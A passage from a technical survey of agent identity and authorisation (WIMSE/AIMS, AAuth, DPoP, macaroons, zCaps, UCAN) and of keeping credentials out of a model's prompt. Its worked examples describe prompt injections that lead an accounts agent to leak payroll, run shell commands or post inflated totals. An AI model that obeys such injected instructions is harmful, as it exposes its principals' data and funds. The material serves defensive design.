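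The credential can be a certificate for mutual TLS or a Workload Identity Token, which contains the workload's identifier and public key. The token works only with a fresh signature from the private key. The agent can provide this signature in a separate proof, much as in DPoP, or by signing the whole message. WIMSE's rules for HTTP signatures require the agent to sign the method, the path and query, the digest of the body and the identity token. These signatures therefore cover the parts of the request that DPoP doesn't sign.

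### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues bring these parts together in the IETF draft that treats an agent as a workload. Their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), lists the functions a company needs, from identifiers and credentials to monitoring, and assigns existing standards to each. It is not a product or a new protocol. Lombardo, one of the draft's co-authors, explains the reasoning in *Assembly Required*. He saw new proposals for agent identity with their own token formats, and concluded that the standards already existed but people lacked a plan for combining them.

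The July 2026 text requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, along with credentials that cryptographically bind the identifier to the agent and include an expiry date. The text calls static API keys an antipattern because they are not cryptographically bound to the agent, do not convey identity, usually live long, and are hard for operators to replace.

An agent's single identifier can cover several running copies. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose and may consist of several running instances. If the furniture maker ran three copies of its accounts agent at month end and treated them as one workload, the ledger's log would show the same name for all three.

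The draft is also less strict about key binding than its treatment of API keys suggests. It lists SPIFFE's JWT-SVID, a short-lived bearer token, among its credential formats. A bearer token cannot show that the communicating agent controls the identifier, which the draft's own principle requires.

The draft also permits OAuth access tokens that are not bound to a key. Under the draft, agents authenticate to the authorisation server with their workload credentials instead of a long-lived client secret. For the access tokens the server then issues, the draft refers to the general advice on OAuth security, under which servers "should" bind them to a key. A company could follow the draft, give every agent a certificate, and still have its agents send plain bearer tokens to the ledger.

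The draft allows companies to keep private keys in a security chip or an isolated part of the processor, which makes them harder to copy, but does not require this for systems to work together. A private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an API key. An agent that can run shell commands under the account that owns the file can read it, so the draft's separate rule that the model must never have access to credentials matters for private keys too.

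The WIMSE group, which adopted the draft, can still change any of these rules, because its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, is a working document. The parts it builds on are also unfinished. In June 2026 the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven documents from the group, including those on the identifier, the credentials and the proof formats, and all seven were drafts. Lombardo's claim that the standards are written and the protocols mature fits OAuth, mutual TLS and SPIFFE better than it fits WIMSE's own formats.

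### AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need a new protocol. The IETF has not endorsed his AAuth draft, last revised on 25 September 2026. AAuth requires the agent to sign every request with an HTTP Message Signature, and no credential can be used just by holding it.

For the supplier's portal, the simplest form would work like this:

1. The accounts agent generates a key pair and proves to its agent provider, a server that manages agents' identities, that it is a genuine instance.
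2. The provider issues an agent token, which ties the key to an identifier such as `aauth:accounts-7@maker.example`.
3. The agent signs its request to the portal and includes the agent token.
4. The portal fetches the provider's public keys from a standard location at maker.example, verifies the token and the signature, and decides whether to serve this agent.

Nobody has to register the agent with the portal beforehand. Hardt sees this as a central difference from OAuth, in which each authorisation server assigns its own name to a client, so GitHub does not recognise a name issued by Google. Agents find services while they work, so a developer cannot register an agent with all of them in advance. In his view, SPIFFE and WIMSE do not solve this problem because they operate within one company's trust domain.

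AAuth also lets a service issue a signed statement of the access an agent is requesting, whereas in OAuth the service only checks tokens. The statement identifies the service, the agent's key and the requested scope. The agent takes it to a "person server", which represents the person or organisation behind the agent and obtains consent. The person server then issues a token for that access or, if the service has its own policy server, gets one from that server. Because the service signed the statement, an attacker can't substitute another service along the way.

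Extending OAuth with DPoP adds a key while keeping the existing login servers, client names and approval screens. Hardt recommends this for companies that already use OAuth. His case for a new protocol rests on its other changes, mainly portable names and the person server. The argument from portable names has weakened. Kasselman and colleagues point to a newer OAuth mechanism in which a client uses a web address as its name and publishes its details there. A server that has never dealt with the client can look up those details, so the client can use the same name everywhere without registering. This mechanism is also still a draft, and it does not by itself bind tokens to a key.

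AAuth differs from the other proposals in this section over naming the agent to the service. The protocol has five modes, because a service may need to know which agent is calling, which person is behind it, or what that person has agreed to. In three of the modes, the service learns who the person is but never sees the agent's identifier. Hardt leaves the identifier out deliberately, because a service that could see which company supplied the agent could refuse agents from its competitors, and a customer who changed suppliers would appear to the service as someone new. The person server keeps the record of what the agent did.

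In those modes the supplier's portal could identify the furniture maker but not the agent that posted the summary for it. The supplier probably needs no more than that. To stop one faulty agent without stopping the others, the ledger's administrators would have to choose one of the two modes that reveal the agent's identifier or rely on the person server to find it. Either way, each request is still tied to one key, so a thief could not use a copied token without that key.

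AAuth requires agents to sign the method, host and path of every request and the field that conveys their key, but not always the body. It requires a digest of the body for requests to person servers and policy servers, because those bodies determine what the agent may do. Other services must request the digest, since some of them handle uploads whose digest the sender can't easily compute in advance. If the portal doesn't request the digest, an intruder at a proxy could change the total in a posting, as with DPoP.

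### Managing the keys

The most common objection is the work of managing the keys, since a company with a thousand agents has to generate, renew and withdraw a thousand of them. Supporters answer that software can do almost all of this. With DPoP, the harness makes its own key for each task and discards it afterwards. With SPIFFE, the provisioning component issues and replaces keys automatically. Nobody needs to back up such a key, because an agent that loses it can get another the same way it got the first.

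Agents whose credentials renew automatically depend on the service that issues them. Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk that agents stop because a credential has expired, but this is true only while the issuer works. If an agent's credentials last five minutes and the issuer fails for ten, the agent stops. Carleton advises making credentials as short-lived as the system's availability allows. The issuer also becomes a valuable target, since an attacker who controls it can obtain a valid credential in any agent's name. Hardt lists the person server as a high-value target too.

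Retiring an agent also needs care. In a June 2026 review of the AIMS draft, Yaron Sheffer, a long-standing contributor to IETF security standards, noted that the draft explained how to issue and renew credentials but not how to end them (quoted in full in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). He also asked how long a company should keep a retired agent's identifier on record, because investigators may need to know months later who `agent-7` was. The July text still describes only issue and renewal. In a small company, a list of past identifiers may be enough, as long as it prevents anyone from giving an old name to a new agent.

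This extra work is easiest to justify where a single stolen credential could cause a large loss. A company that already runs SPIFFE for its other software can add agents with little extra work. If the ledger supports DPoP, the furniture maker, with one accounts agent, would do better to start with that, because it needs no certificate authority or provisioning system.

### Services that accept only bearer tokens

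The ledger may well not support credentials bound to an agent's key. Under the current MCP rules, clients send tokens in bearer form, and Skverer found that about half of MCP servers relied on static credentials. A service that requires only an API key will never check the agent's own key, however good that key is.

A partial upgrade can also mislead administrators. Suppose the furniture maker's authorisation server adds thumbprints to its tokens, but the ledger doesn't support DPoP. Software that reads JSON Web Tokens normally ignores claims it doesn't recognise, so the ledger would skip the thumbprint and accept the token from anyone who sent it as an ordinary bearer token. An administrator who decoded the token would see a key-bound credential, yet a thief could use it without the key. The administrator can test for this by sending a bound token without a proof and checking that the ledger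 refuses it.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging credentials for services that cannot check keys. The agent authenticates to an exchange server with its key-bound credential and receives a second credential that the old service accepts. The second credential may be a bearer token, but it can be short-lived and restricted to that service, and the company no longer stores a permanent key in a configuration file. When it is a bearer token, the agent's call to the old service has the same protection as with any other short-lived bearer token.

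Lombardo says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have all introduced endpoints where a customer's workload can authenticate with its own identity instead of a static API key. He takes this as confirmation of the AIMS model. It does show demand for replacing static keys, but it is weaker evidence for key binding, because a service can accept a workload's identity at the start and then issue an ordinary bearer token for later requests.

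AAuth can be adopted gradually. When a service refuses a request, it can say in the same response that it accepts either a bearer token or a signature, and each client uses whichever it supports. The service can also keep its existing OAuth tokens and accept them from AAuth clients only as part of a signed request. However, service operators still have to write and maintain code to verify signatures, and many will see little reason to do so until customers ask.

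### Agents rented from another company

Sheffer's most serious objection is that the AIMS model assumes the company controls its agents. The model works much better for software that a company builds, runs and can inspect than for agents that it buys or rents from vendors and combines into a system. The company may be unable to attest such an agent (obtain trustworthy evidence of what software it runs), install credentials in it, or decide when its identity ends. This objection concerns how widely the draft applies rather than its design, and Sheffer otherwise strongly supports it.

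The currency agent is a small example. Another company runs it on its own servers, so the furniture maker's provisioning component cannot detect which machine the agent is on or which software image started it. The furniture maker could send the other company a private key to install, but then it would be distributing a secret, which key binding was meant to avoid.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic but writes that the draft does not represent the company's position, proposes that the platform hosting an agent should vouch for it. In the case of the currency agent it would work as follows:

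1. The furniture maker's administrator tells its authorisation server, once, to trust statements from the platform's issuer. The platform must run a separate issuer for each customer, so that a statement about one customer's agent cannot pass for a statement about another's.
2. The platform creates agents as needed, without contacting the furniture maker.
3. When the currency agent needs access, the platform signs a statement that contains the agent's permanent identifier, its properties (such as its role) and an expiry time. The sample statement in the draft lasts five minutes.
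4. The authorisation server accepts the statement even if it has never seen this agent before, and issues a short-lived access token. The furniture maker's own rules determine which permissions go with which properties.
5. To retire the agent, the platform stops signing statements about it. With a five-minute statement and a one-hour access token, the agent's access would end within 65 minutes at most.

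This gives the furniture maker a name for each rented agent and a way to limit its access without installing anything on the platform. It does not provide key binding. The signed statement is a bearer credential, so someone who copied it within its five-minute lifetime could exchange it for an access token in the agent's name. Carleton lists proof of possession as unfinished work and describes the draft as exploratory, with most sections still placeholders. The proposal covers only agents that act for themselves, not those that act for a user such as the finance clerk.

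AAuth's agent provider fills a similar role, and its tokens are key-bound. If the currency company ran an agent provider, its agent could generate its own key and the furniture maker could verify every request. But the furniture maker could reliably establish only which agent had called. It would still rely on the currency company for what that agent runs, who else can use its key, and whether the company withdraws the key after a break-in. Hardt accepts a version of this limit for actions an agent takes on its own machine, where he says a person's influence comes from the choice of agent provider.

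A buyer can reduce this reliance by asking the vendor for hardware-backed evidence of what software is running. AIMS allows such evidence but does not require it. The evidence can show that the currency agent runs the program its vendor published, but the furniture maker would still need a reason to trust that program with its invoices.

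## The case for capabilities, which authorise whoever holds them

An AAuth signature or a SPIFFE certificate lets the ledger establish who is calling and then look up what that caller may do. Supporters of capabilities think services should not base authorisation on the caller's identity. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues make this case in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body that develops identity standards. They would replace the question "Who are you?" with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

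A capability is enough by itself to authorise whoever holds it, because it both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* compares this to sharing a Google document. The owner can either list the people who may open it, or create a link, which is a simple capability because it works for anyone who has it.

The argument against deciding by identity is that the service applies every right anyone has given an agent to each request the agent makes. If the agent reads a message that mentions a file and then asks for that file, the service applies all of those rights, whoever wrote the message. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. The code-security company Semgrep describes an MCP client that connects to a file server, a database, an email server and a command shell.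 Because the client can use all four at any time, an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent run a shell command.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example is older than the web. Norm Hardy published it in 1988 as *The Confused Deputy*, about the time-sharing company Tymshare, whose customers ran programs on a shared computer. According to Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), it happened like this:

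1. Tymshare's operators kept a compiler for the FORTRAN programming language in a system directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory, so it had permission to write to SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the customers' billing records. Customers had no permission to write to it.
4. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. Someone named BILL.
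5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and agreed.
6. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for both the operators and the customer. The operating system enforced permissions correctly, and a stricter check of the compiler's identity would have changed nothing. The customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler's own permission gave access to the file.

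With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass it a capability for the output file. The compiler would write each kind of data with the capability it had received for that purpose. A customer who couldn't write to BILL would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

### The same mistake in the ledger

Suppose the accounts agent also prepares payroll reports, so its identity has permission to read the payroll table. The finance clerk asks it to total the timber supplier's invoices and post a summary to the supplier's portal. The memo on one invoice contains an instruction to attach the September payroll, and the model follows it.

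| Step | Access by identity | Access by capability |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk starts the task | The harness logs in to the ledger as the accounts agent | The harness receives one capability for reading the timber supplier's invoices and one for posting to the portal |
| The model asks for the payroll table | The harness sends the request under the agent's identity | The harness has no payroll capability to send |
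| The ledger decides | It sends the table, because the accounts agent may read payroll | It refuses |
| The harness posts the summary | The supplier receives the payroll | The supplier receives no payroll data |

Semgrep gives a similar example, in which an agent has a capability that lets it read one quarter's reports for five minutes. A report contains an instruction to delete all files, and the server refuses because the agent has no capability to delete files. Both are worked examples, not experiments with a real model.

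Much of the protection here comes from the narrow grant, and an OAuth token with an equally narrow scope would also have kept the payroll safe. Capabilities have a clearer advantage when one agent does several jobs at once. If the payroll task and the supplier task run under the same identity, the ledger can't distinguish their requests. With capabilities, the harness can give the payroll capability only to the payroll task.

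The harness still has to keep capabilities separate, though. If it pools them and lets the model pick, the attack in the memo works again. Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare capabilities to keys in *Capability Myths Demolished*, and warn that a program that tries every key it has on a locked door can still become a confused deputy. It has to keep track of what each key is for. Semgrep's claim that capability systems have no confused deputies is therefore too strong.

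### Are access lists and capabilities equivalent?

Many services keep an access control list for each resource, which states who may use it and how. A common objection to capabilities is that they record the same information in a different order. For the furniture maker, the information might be:

| | Invoices | Payroll | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | Read | Read | Read |
| Audit agent | Read | None | None |

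An access list stores one column of this table with each resource, while a capability system stores one row with each agent. The choice between them would hardly matter if they differed only in this way.

Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot and leaves out the rules for changing it. They find three differences once programs run and share access.

- **Naming a resource.** Under an access list, a program names a resource and the system finds the permission separately. Hardy's customer exploited that separation. A capability carries the name and the permission together.
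- **Starting new programs.** An access list needs an entry for every party, so administrators list stable accounts and give all of an account's programs the same rights. If a harness starts 40 sub-agents for 30 seconds each, nobody will write 40 entries. In a capability system, each sub-agent starts with whatever its parent passes to it.
- **Changing who has access.** Whoever may edit an access list can usually change all of it. The holder of a capability can pass on only what they have.

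Only the difference in naming follows from the design. Miller and colleagues say the other two differences come from how people have built access lists, and that in theory a list could contain individual processes.

Critics have also claimed that capability systems can't stop authority from spreading (the confinement problem) or take it back (revocation). In the best-known argument about confinement, published by W. E. Boebert in 1984, a public program has a capability to write to a public file and stores that capability in the file. A secret program, which may read public files, then reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

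Miller and colleagues answer that this works only if programs can save a capability as ordinary data. In most capability systems, the operating system or programming language holds the capabilities and lets programs pass them only through channels it controls. A program can then give a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. The furniture maker can therefore prevent the accounts agent from sharing its access with the currency agent by not connecting the two.

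Supporters of capabilities handle revocation with a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on. The accounts agent gives the currency agent a capability for the forwarder instead of its own capability for the ledger. When the work is done, the accounts agent tells the forwarder to stop. The currency agent and anyone it shared the capability with still have it, but their requests no longer reach the ledger.

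Miller and colleagues concede that both criticisms are correct for capabilities that behave like freely copied keys. This matters for AI agents because a capability sent over the web is normally a string, which can be included in any text, including a prompt. Their answer on confinement therefore fails as soon as a harness lets the string reach the model. Revocation is easier to restore, since the company can run a forwarder as a web service or have the ledger keep a list of cancelled capabilities.

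### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability for the web that its holder can restrict without asking the issuer. The design starts from cookies, the strings that websites use to recognise a logged-in browser. In their conference slides, Birgisson and colleagues object that cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon is like a cookie with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and any holder can add to the list.

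The design relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a text and returns a short value. Nobody can feasibly compute the value for a new text without the key, or work out the key from the value.

The ledger has a secret key *K*. To issue a macaroon with the identifier *id*, it computes a first signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a caveat *c*₁ by using the current signature as the key for the next hash:

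*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

Each further caveat adds a hash, *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ). The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in order, and only the last signature. Anyone with the public key can check the digital signatures in earlier sections, but checking this one requires the same secret key *K* used to issue it, so the ledger can check it and an outsider can't.

Suppose the accounts agent has a macaroon for reading every table in the ledger and wants to give the currency agent the invoices table for ten minutes:

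1. At 09:00 UTC on 30 September 2026, the accounts agent's harness takes its macaroon, which has the identifier `ledger-58` and the signature *s*₀.
2. It adds the caveat `table = invoices` and computes *s*₁ from *s*₀.
3. It adds a second caveat with the time limit and computes *s*₂ from *s*₁.
4. It sends the currency agent the narrowed macaroon, without *s*₀ or *s*₁:

```text
identifier: ledger-58
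caveat: table = invoices
caveat: time < 2026-09-30T09:10Z
signature: s2
```

5. The currency agent includes the macaroon in its request. The ledger starts from *K*, recomputes all three signatures and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The harness narrowed the credential on its own by computing two hashes. With OAuth token exchange, it would have had to request a new token from the authorisation server.

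The currency agent might try to undo the restrictions:

| What the currency agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the time limit and keeps *s*₂ | The ledger computes *s*₁, which doesn't match |
| Deletes the time limit and replaces *s*₂ with *s*₁ | It doesn't have *s*₁ and can't work back to it from *s*₂ |
| Changes `invoices` to `payroll` | The ledger computes different signatures, which don't match |
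| Adds the caveat `table = payroll` | The signature is valid, but no request can satisfy both table caveats |
| Adds a later time limit | The signature is valid, but the earlier limit still applies |

This works only if the ledger enforces every caveat and refuses any macaroon with a caveat it doesn't understand. The narrowing also leaves the sender's access unchanged. The accounts agent still has *s*₀ and can read every table, so an instruction injected into its own prompt could exploit the same access as before. To protect against that, the harness would have to narrow the agent's macaroon at the start of each task and put the broad one out of the agent's reach.

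Macaroons can use familiar OAuth restrictions, such as scope, audience and expiry, as caveats (Madden, 2024). Madden's slides also list reasons not to use macaroons, starting with the lack of a standard. He calls the most common software library for them "quirky, not widely liked". A company that chose macaroons for its ledger would probably have to persuade each supplier to write special code for them.

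### When someone steals a capability

A plain macaroon works for anyone who has a copy. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013), which gives macaroons formal security definitions, classes them as bearer credentials. If the currency agent's ten-minute macaroon leaks, a thief can make twice as many requests with it on average as with the five-minute OAuth token. But the thief can read only invoices, and a third caveat could have limited the macaroon to invoices from the timber supplier.

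Supporters of capabilities disagree about whether narrowing them is enough. In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) take what they call a strong stance that bearer tokens are dangerous at any layer. They favour capabilities that name the public key of the party who may use them. Such capabilities do not authorise whoever holds them, though the key can be a throwaway one with no name attached. The document is a DIF working-group draft and still needs approval from DIF's steering committee.

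Two such designs are zCaps (Authorization Capabilities) and UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network). In both, a capability is a chain of signed grants. For the ledger, the chain would work roughly like this:

1. The ledger's owner signs a grant that lets the accounts agent's key read the ledger.
2. The accounts agent signs a narrower grant to the currency agent's key, without contacting any server.
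3. The currency agent signs its request and sends it with the grants.
4. The ledger checks every signature and checks that no grant allows more than the one before it.

A holder can narrow a zCap by extending its web address, for example from `/invoices` to `/invoices/timber`, removing permitted actions or bringing the expiry forward. They can narrow a UCAN by making its command more specific, for example changing `/ledger` to `/ledger/read`, or by adding conditions on the command's arguments.

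KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) builds on zCaps. It adds documents that identify a party as an agent, a person, an organisation or a service, and a caveat that sets a monetary limit. Every MCP request carries a proof that is valid for at most 60 seconds and covers the tool's name and arguments, which DPoP proofs do not cover.

### DIF's comparison

Zagidulin and Caballero compare these designs with systems that decide mainly by identity or through a central server. Their criteria come from the computer scientist Marc Stiegler's list of seven features of everyday sharing. In Bucci and colleagues' account of the list, people can share without delay, share only part of what they have, let others share it onward, combine things from several sources, take back what they have shared, hold someone responsible, and share across organisations. The table below gives six of the verdicts. Cedar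 is a policy language that originated at Amazon, and AuthZEN is a standard way for a service to request a decision from a policy server.

| Criterion | zCaps and UCAN | KYA-OS | AAuth | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient can't get more than the giver had | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Resists confused deputies | Yes | Yes | Yes, except when the service decides by the agent's identity alone | No | No |
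| Recipients can pass access on | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works between organisations | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial | No |
| A participant can revoke a grant | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Distinguishes the agent from whoever is responsible for it | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |

OAuth has a chapter but no scorecard of its own. Zagidulin and Caballero point out that when an authorisation server exchanges one OAuth token for another, revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second.

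The verdicts depend on criteria that mostly describe what capability systems were built to do. DIF also has a stake in the result, since one of its working groups develops KYA-OS and Deville names Zagidulin as that group's co-chair. Still, the draft does describe weaknesses in KYA-OS. For instance, the service has to look up the chain of grants in a registry, and an agent can't revoke a grant it has received.

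AAuth has a "partial" on narrowing because Hardt chose not to require that, when one agent calls another, the second agent's access be a subset of the first's. Instead, the person server judges each step against the purpose of the task, which Hardt's draft describes as "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules". The currency agent might, for example, need a paid feed of exchange rates that the accounts agent can't use. A capability system can handle that case too, because the currency agent can hold its own capability for the feed. Hardt's approach helps more when the task changes partway through, but it relies on the person server's judgement, whereas a zCap relies on a mechanical check.

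None of the three capability designs has a standard way to forbid a recipient from passing access on. DIF defends this omission because a recipient who is forbidden to delegate can still share its key or relay requests, and the log then shows the wrong party. Revocation also needs a connection in every design DIF examined. The accounts agent can grant access while cut off from every server, but a cancellation can't take effect until someone sends it to the ledger.

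### Adding names to capabilities

Several proposals from 2026 still narrow permissions at each delegation, but also tie the token to an identity. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, 2026) describes a signed token that names the agent, the issuer, the service and the limits on use. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that lets it reserve tickets for up to $1,500, but not pay for them. When the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones for exact payments. An airline that receives a token checks that each delegation narrowed the permissions granted by the one before.

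Subramanian and Sengupta call this a bearer token, and say that a service "may further require" the agent to prove control of its identity. If the airline doesn't require that proof, a thief can use a copied token even though it names the agent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions two related systems. AIP uses signed credentials that tie delegated authority to particular invocations. CAPMAS chooses the scope by its meaning, so that the permissions fit the task, and then adds caveats to macaroons. The hash chain prevents later recipients from widening the scope, but it doesn't ensure that the initial scope was well chosen.

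The accounts agent could also bind the ten-minute macaroon to the currency agent's key, because Madden's list of usable caveats includes `cnf`, the field that DPoP uses for a key's thumbprint.

Adding a name doesn't change the basis of the ledger's decision as long as the ledger still requires a valid grant. It is less clear how useful the name is. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the serial number of a car that has hit yours, when you want to know who was driving. An agent that exists for seconds can't take responsibility, so they would trace the grant to the person who set the task or the company that supplied the agent.

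Binding also brings back the problem of keeping a secret. Bucci and colleagues admit that every form of capability they consider depends on a secret, either the token itself or a key, and that nobody knows whether agents can protect it. KYA-OS leaves the private key in the agent's own process by default. Zagidulin and Caballero want a separate component to hold it, as do those who would keep all keys away from the model.

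### Permissions nobody predicted

A narrow grant protects the ledger only if someone can say in advance what the task needs. For an ordinary program, a developer can read the code and list the files it opens. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it may discover a resource or choose another tool after seeing the first results. The accounts agent might find that a timber invoice refers to a credit note in a table its capability doesn't cover.

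Deville reports an example from Nicola Gallo, who co-chairs DIF's working group on agents. An agent books a rental car to match a flight, but the flight becomes unavailable and the agent has to cancel the car. Nobody could have granted the agent beforehand a capability for cancelling that booking, because the booking didn't exist yet. A capability for cancelling any booking would have been much too broad.

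Deville proposes that the rental company issue the capability when it makes the booking. The capability would let the agent that made booking CAR-123 cancel only that booking, and only until pickup. This is a good solution for anything an agent creates. For example, when the accounts agent posts a summary, the portal could return a capability for correcting that summary.

It doesn't help with the credit note, which existed before the task and belongs to someone else. The agent has to ask for access. When an agent asks often, according to Bucci and colleagues, the user considers the first few requests carefully, then clicks "OK" without thinking, and finally grants broad access to stop the interruptions. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for another plan that fits its existing permissions. They also suggest giving it limited access to explore, and having it ask for more only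 once it knows what it needs. The furniture maker could let the accounts agent see the titles and dates of all documents but open only the timber supplier's invoices. The agent would then ask once, for one credit note, and the clerk could see what the request was for.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work, such as investigating why a quarter's figures don't add up, because a capability narrow enough to be safe would constantly stop the agent. It is weaker for the monthly summary, which needs the same few permissions every time, and where one unexpected credit note takes a minute of the clerk's time.

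### Misuse of a valid capability

An injected instruction can also be for an action that the agent's capabilities allow. If the invoice memo tells the model to post a total that is €2,000 too high, the model can do so with the two capabilities it already has, and the ledger and the portal would accept every request. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and a language model that follows a stranger's instructions has the same effect as a bad program.

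Capabilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Deville reports Zagidulin's concern about an agent that gets read permission from one source and write permission from another, then combines them in a way nobody approved. For example, the accounts agent needs to read invoices and post to the portal, so it could reveal the supplier's private discount terms if other customers can see the portal. Zagidulin thinks agents need identifiers for this reason. An identifier would help a service detect that one agent holds both permissions, but somebody would still have to write the rule against combining them.

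Agents can jointly exceed what a user wanted even when each stays within the limits of its own capability. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants to buy one item. The user's agent asks two other agents to help and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A service can't prevent this by checking only that each grant is narrower than its parent. Besides checking that a capability is valid, it has to keep a shared count of purchases and reserve the purchase for one agent before the other can act.

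A more common failure may be losing a restriction on the way to the service. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send email, so the mail server correctly accepts a message to Bob. A capability prevents this only if it specifies the recipient and the content and the mail server checks both.

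Supporters can reply that a capability makes such limits possible and keeps later recipients from removing them. The furniture maker could issue a capability to pay one approved invoice, once, for its exact amount and to the supplier's registered bank account. The model would then decide only whether and when to pay. The clerk would still have to notice a false invoice.

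## The case for keeping credentials and keys away from the model

Every design so far depends on a secret (an access token, a macaroon or a private key), which an agent can reveal once the secret's text reaches its model. Supporters of the fourth position would keep the secret in the harness or a credential broker, so that the model receives the ledger's invoices but never the token used to fetch them.

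Much of their argument comes from the ordinary rules for protecting cryptographic keys. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* sets these out for US government agencies, and other organisations can follow them voluntarily. Four of the rules matter most here:

1. Generate keys inside a tested cryptographic module, which is hardware or software that performs cryptographic operations behind a defined boundary. An owner who generates a private signing key must not give it to anyone else.
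2. Keep unencrypted keys inside protected containers, for as short a time as possible, and prevent people from viewing them.
3. Let only authorised parties use a key, and record every access, including failed attempts.
4. Destroy all copies as soon as nobody needs them, in a way that leaves no recoverable trace.

### A key in the prompt

Putting a key in a model's prompt fits badly with all four rules. The evidence comes partly from documented systems and partly from inference about how a harness works.

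| Rule | What happens to a key in the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generate it in a protected place and don't hand it out | The harness sends it to the computers that run the model, which often belong to another company | Bolin documents that Codex sends its prompts to OpenAI's service; treating this as handing out the key is an inference |
| Keep it unencrypted only briefly, in a protected container | It stays in plain text in the prompt of every later call | Documented for Codex, which re-sends the history until it shortens it |
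| Restrict and record its use | The model can repeat it in any output, and no component has to approve or record this | Inferred from how a model and a harness divide the work |
| Destroy every copy | Copies can remain in logs, caches, summaries and other agents' prompts | NIST's August 2026 blog post reports keys left in logs; copies in caches and summaries are an inference |

The number of copies grows with the length of the task. If a key enters the prompt after call *k* of a task with *n* calls, and the harness never shortens the history, it sends the key in each of the remaining *n* − *k* calls. Suppose the monthly summary takes 40 calls and an error page puts a key in the prompt after the fifth. The harness then sends the key 35 times. If the model's provider and the furniture maker's debugging log both store every request, there are 70 stored copies by the end of the task. To follow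 the fourth rule, the furniture maker would have to find its own 35 and persuade the provider to delete the rest.

Encrypting the key doesn't solve this. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the same guidance, requires organisations either to encrypt a secret key that leaves its module or to control physical access to it. A model can't sign anything with an encrypted key, so the harness would have to decrypt it first. Even with the decrypted key, the model would normally ask another program to compute the signature. That program can fetch the key itself, so the model doesn't need it.

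NIST lets an organisation share its own signing key with its employees and devices, so a company that runs the model on its own computers could argue that the key never left the organisation. A throwaway key left in an old log also does less harm than a permanent one, because the token bound to it has probably expired. Neither point helps if an injected instruction makes the model reveal the key while the task is still running.

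### The model-access rule

For this reason, the July 2026 AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires that the language model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials", or to credentials the agent may need for tools and services. The rule is meant to keep the model from using the credentials, exposing them, or disclosing them after a prompt injection.

Sheffer had asked for such a rule in his review of 3 June. He considered the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and he wanted the architecture to require the separation instead of leaving it to each developer. His request mentioned cryptographic credentials, and the July text also covers whatever else a tool needs, such as a plain API key.

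In IETF documents, "MUST NOT" in capitals marks an absolute requirement. But the draft's intended status is "Informational", so it would not become a standard that companies have to meet. Sheffer pointed out this mismatch in the same review.

Bu, who replied to Sheffer the next day, wanted a stricter separation. Bu would treat the part of the agent that faces the model as untrusted, and keep tokens, signing keys and proofs of possession behind a component that checks each request against its own policy and can refuse it. A developer could follow the AIMS rule with a much simpler component that signs whatever the model submits. The model would then be using the key without seeing it, so the draft's claim that the rule prevents the model from using credentials is true only of direct use.

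### What it means for an agent to hold a key

Under the model-access rule, "the agent holds a key" can only mean that the harness or a broker holds it. This fits NIST's rules, which allow a device or a running process to own a key, often with a person helping to manage it. By verifying the accounts agent's signature, the ledger can confirm that a particular process signed the request, but not what text led the model to ask for it.

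In OpenAI's Codex, a documented example of this separation, the harness keeps the credential for OpenAI's model service out of the prompt. The model can do all its work without that credential, so withholding it has almost no drawback. This doesn't protect other keys, such as one in a project file that the model requests.

A model can't read a key in the harness's memory by producing text, but the key must also be inaccessible to any shell command the model can request.

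### Four places to keep the ledger credential

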